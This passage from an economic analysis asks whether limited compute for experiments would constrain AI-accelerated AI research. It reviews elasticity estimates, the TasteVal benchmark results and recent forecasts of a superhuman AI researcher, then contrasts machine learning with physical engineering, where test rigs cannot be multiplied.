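| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The estimate of 0.89 is the only one in its column below 1, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. Its standard error is about 0.1, so it is also consistent with 1. The choice of compute prices can therefore remove the evidence that the inputs are substitutes.

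The second column has a more serious weakness. The team had no yearly figures for research compute, so it relied on one report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the close fit (R² of 0.98) is weak evidence for the model. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Better data may be coming, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute.

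Which column is the better guide depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can always extrapolate from models a thousandth of full size, the estimate doesn't change, because those models have to grow along with the largest ones. To change the estimate, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. That may be difficult for methods like the Transformer, whose advantage over older networks grew with scale.

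### The supply of AI researchers

Compute could also become the limit by restricting how many AI researchers a company can run. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of compute does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up the rest. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. With fixed compute and staff, progress can keep accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough.

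He measures each with a return, which must exceed 1. For efficiency, the return is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives a return of 1.07.

Tadepalli derives a return for capability of 3.45 from METR's time horizons and the mix of task lengths in its tests. On his assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do.

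Both estimates pass the test, but their 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he says this is not the probability of an explosion. The return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Learning the true rate of improvement in efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

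Tadepalli's model also has an elasticity of substitution, which he sets at 0.61, but it applies between research tasks and between people and AI. The model uses compute only to run AI researchers, so his results cannot show whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop an explosion.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising. They list compute for experiments among the possible bottlenecks and note that better algorithms have historically depended on growing compute.

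### Better judgement about experiments

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments on eight machine-learning tasks, such as selecting training data for a small language model. The AI being tested proposes experiments, a separate coding agent carries them out, and the AI being tested interprets the results. The coding agent is the same in every run, and each run has up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

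They recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and took the best attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. If the expert needed the full 40 hours to reach a score, a model 2.3 times as efficient would match it in about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed greatly between tasks. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

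In the formula for research effort, a 2.3-fold multiplier from better judgement has the same effect as 2.3 times the experimental compute. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 0.5 and there is a hundred times as much labour, the multiplier raises effort from 1.98 to 4.5. Better judgement is therefore most valuable when labour is a poor substitute for experiments.

The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring compute, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. This may be partly because progress slows late in a run. When an expert's score has almost stopped rising, a model that learns slightly faster can match that score with many fewer hours of computing, yet not finish far ahead.

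Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most adjusted or combined published methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs found no new components either. The human experts' submissions also contained none, so the short tasks may not require them. The result leaves open whether AI judgement extends to new kinds of method.

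In most real research, nobody supplies a reliable score after each experiment. When the team withheld the scores on four tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The comparison put the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with scores. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

The largest uncertainty is scale. An H100 can perform at most about 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in 40 hours, and training Grok 4 took roughly 3.5 million times as many. The experiments also ran one after another, whereas a large laboratory runs thousands of chips at once. TasteVal is good evidence that AI can get more out of a small amount of compute, but it doesn't test whether the conclusions would hold in the largest models.

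### Two readings of the recent acceleration

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects better research judgement to matter a great deal. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. One of the group's simplest methods extends the recent improvement in research judgement and gives a date of July or September 2027. Its other simple methods give dates up to mid-2028.

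Their main evidence is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, an effect that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other laboratories. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

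Ruling out training compute does not rule out the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued on 28 November that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. He uses a formula by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>

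With experimental compute fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour. If compute grows at the same rate as labour, it takes only twice as much of each. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% after allowing for the extra compute, compared with METR's tentative 80%. One way to see why is to multiply METR's 80% by labour's exponent of 0.55, which gives 44%.

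If the extra compute was a response to better AI, dividing the credit is partly a matter of definition, but the forecasts still differ. On Tadepalli's account, further acceleration needs more and more experimental compute, so limiting that compute would slow it. If judgement is the main cause, progress could keep speeding up for some time on the same chips.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers the case where σ is 1 and labour and experiments have equal weights. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Because ideas also get harder to find, she thinks the required increase in labour may now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold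 speed-up.

Her calculation makes very strong complementarity less plausible. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. If algorithms at Anthropic are improving two to three times as fast, something besides the amount of labour has probably contributed, such as more experimental compute or better choice of experiments. Otherwise, σ must be higher than 0.5. Outsiders cannot tell which from the redacted report.

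On both readings, the largest computations will still take time. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model to reflect that software improvements take effect only after new training runs. This made very fast acceleration less likely in its forecasts.

When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the AI Futures Project's assumption about judgement with their own measurement, the estimated chance that better judgement alone would produce ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as fast in frontier research as it does on one chip.

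They also added their result to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Progress became self-sustaining over most of the plausible range, provided AI directed all the experiments and no research spending went to people. If people received a third of the spending, this happened only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

### What carries over to physical engineering

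The formula applies to physical engineering if K stands for test rigs and prototypes. Abundant AI designers would then help only until testing became the limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates labour's weight across research and development from its share of spending, about 70%. That share doesn't determine σ, which greatly affects the result. With the same weights, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort 25-fold if σ is 1, but only 3.3-fold if σ is 0.5.

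Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't settle this either, because they come from companies that could buy experiments from a cloud provider at a falling price. Aircraft makers have no such market for flight tests.

Good judgement should save even more time where tests are slow. A 2.3-fold saving on TasteVal cuts 40 hours of computing to 17. The same saving would cut 20 successive six-week fatigue tests from 120 weeks to 52. Nobody has shown that AI can save this much on physical tests, and it will have fewer chances to learn how. Scoring a TasteVal submission typically takes under ten minutes, so a model can practise on thousands of experiments in the time one fatigue test takes.

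The main conclusion that fails is that more compute relieves the shortage. An AI company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI researchers and give them ten times as much compute for experiments, so its research effort rises tenfold whatever the value of σ. An aircraft company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI designers but has the same wind tunnels. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, its effort rises only 1.8-fold. It also cannot turn spare designers' chips into test rigs, the way an AI company can move chips from researchers to experiments.

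A better training method can produce a better AI researcher, which then looks for the next method, but a better bridge does not improve the AI that designed it. Bridge designers would still benefit from faster progress in AI, and some of their work, such as checking a layout for collisions, is already done on computers. Where engineers trust a simulation enough to skip the physical test, as Boeing does for some engine housings, extra chips can run both the AI designers and the tests, much as they do in machine learning.
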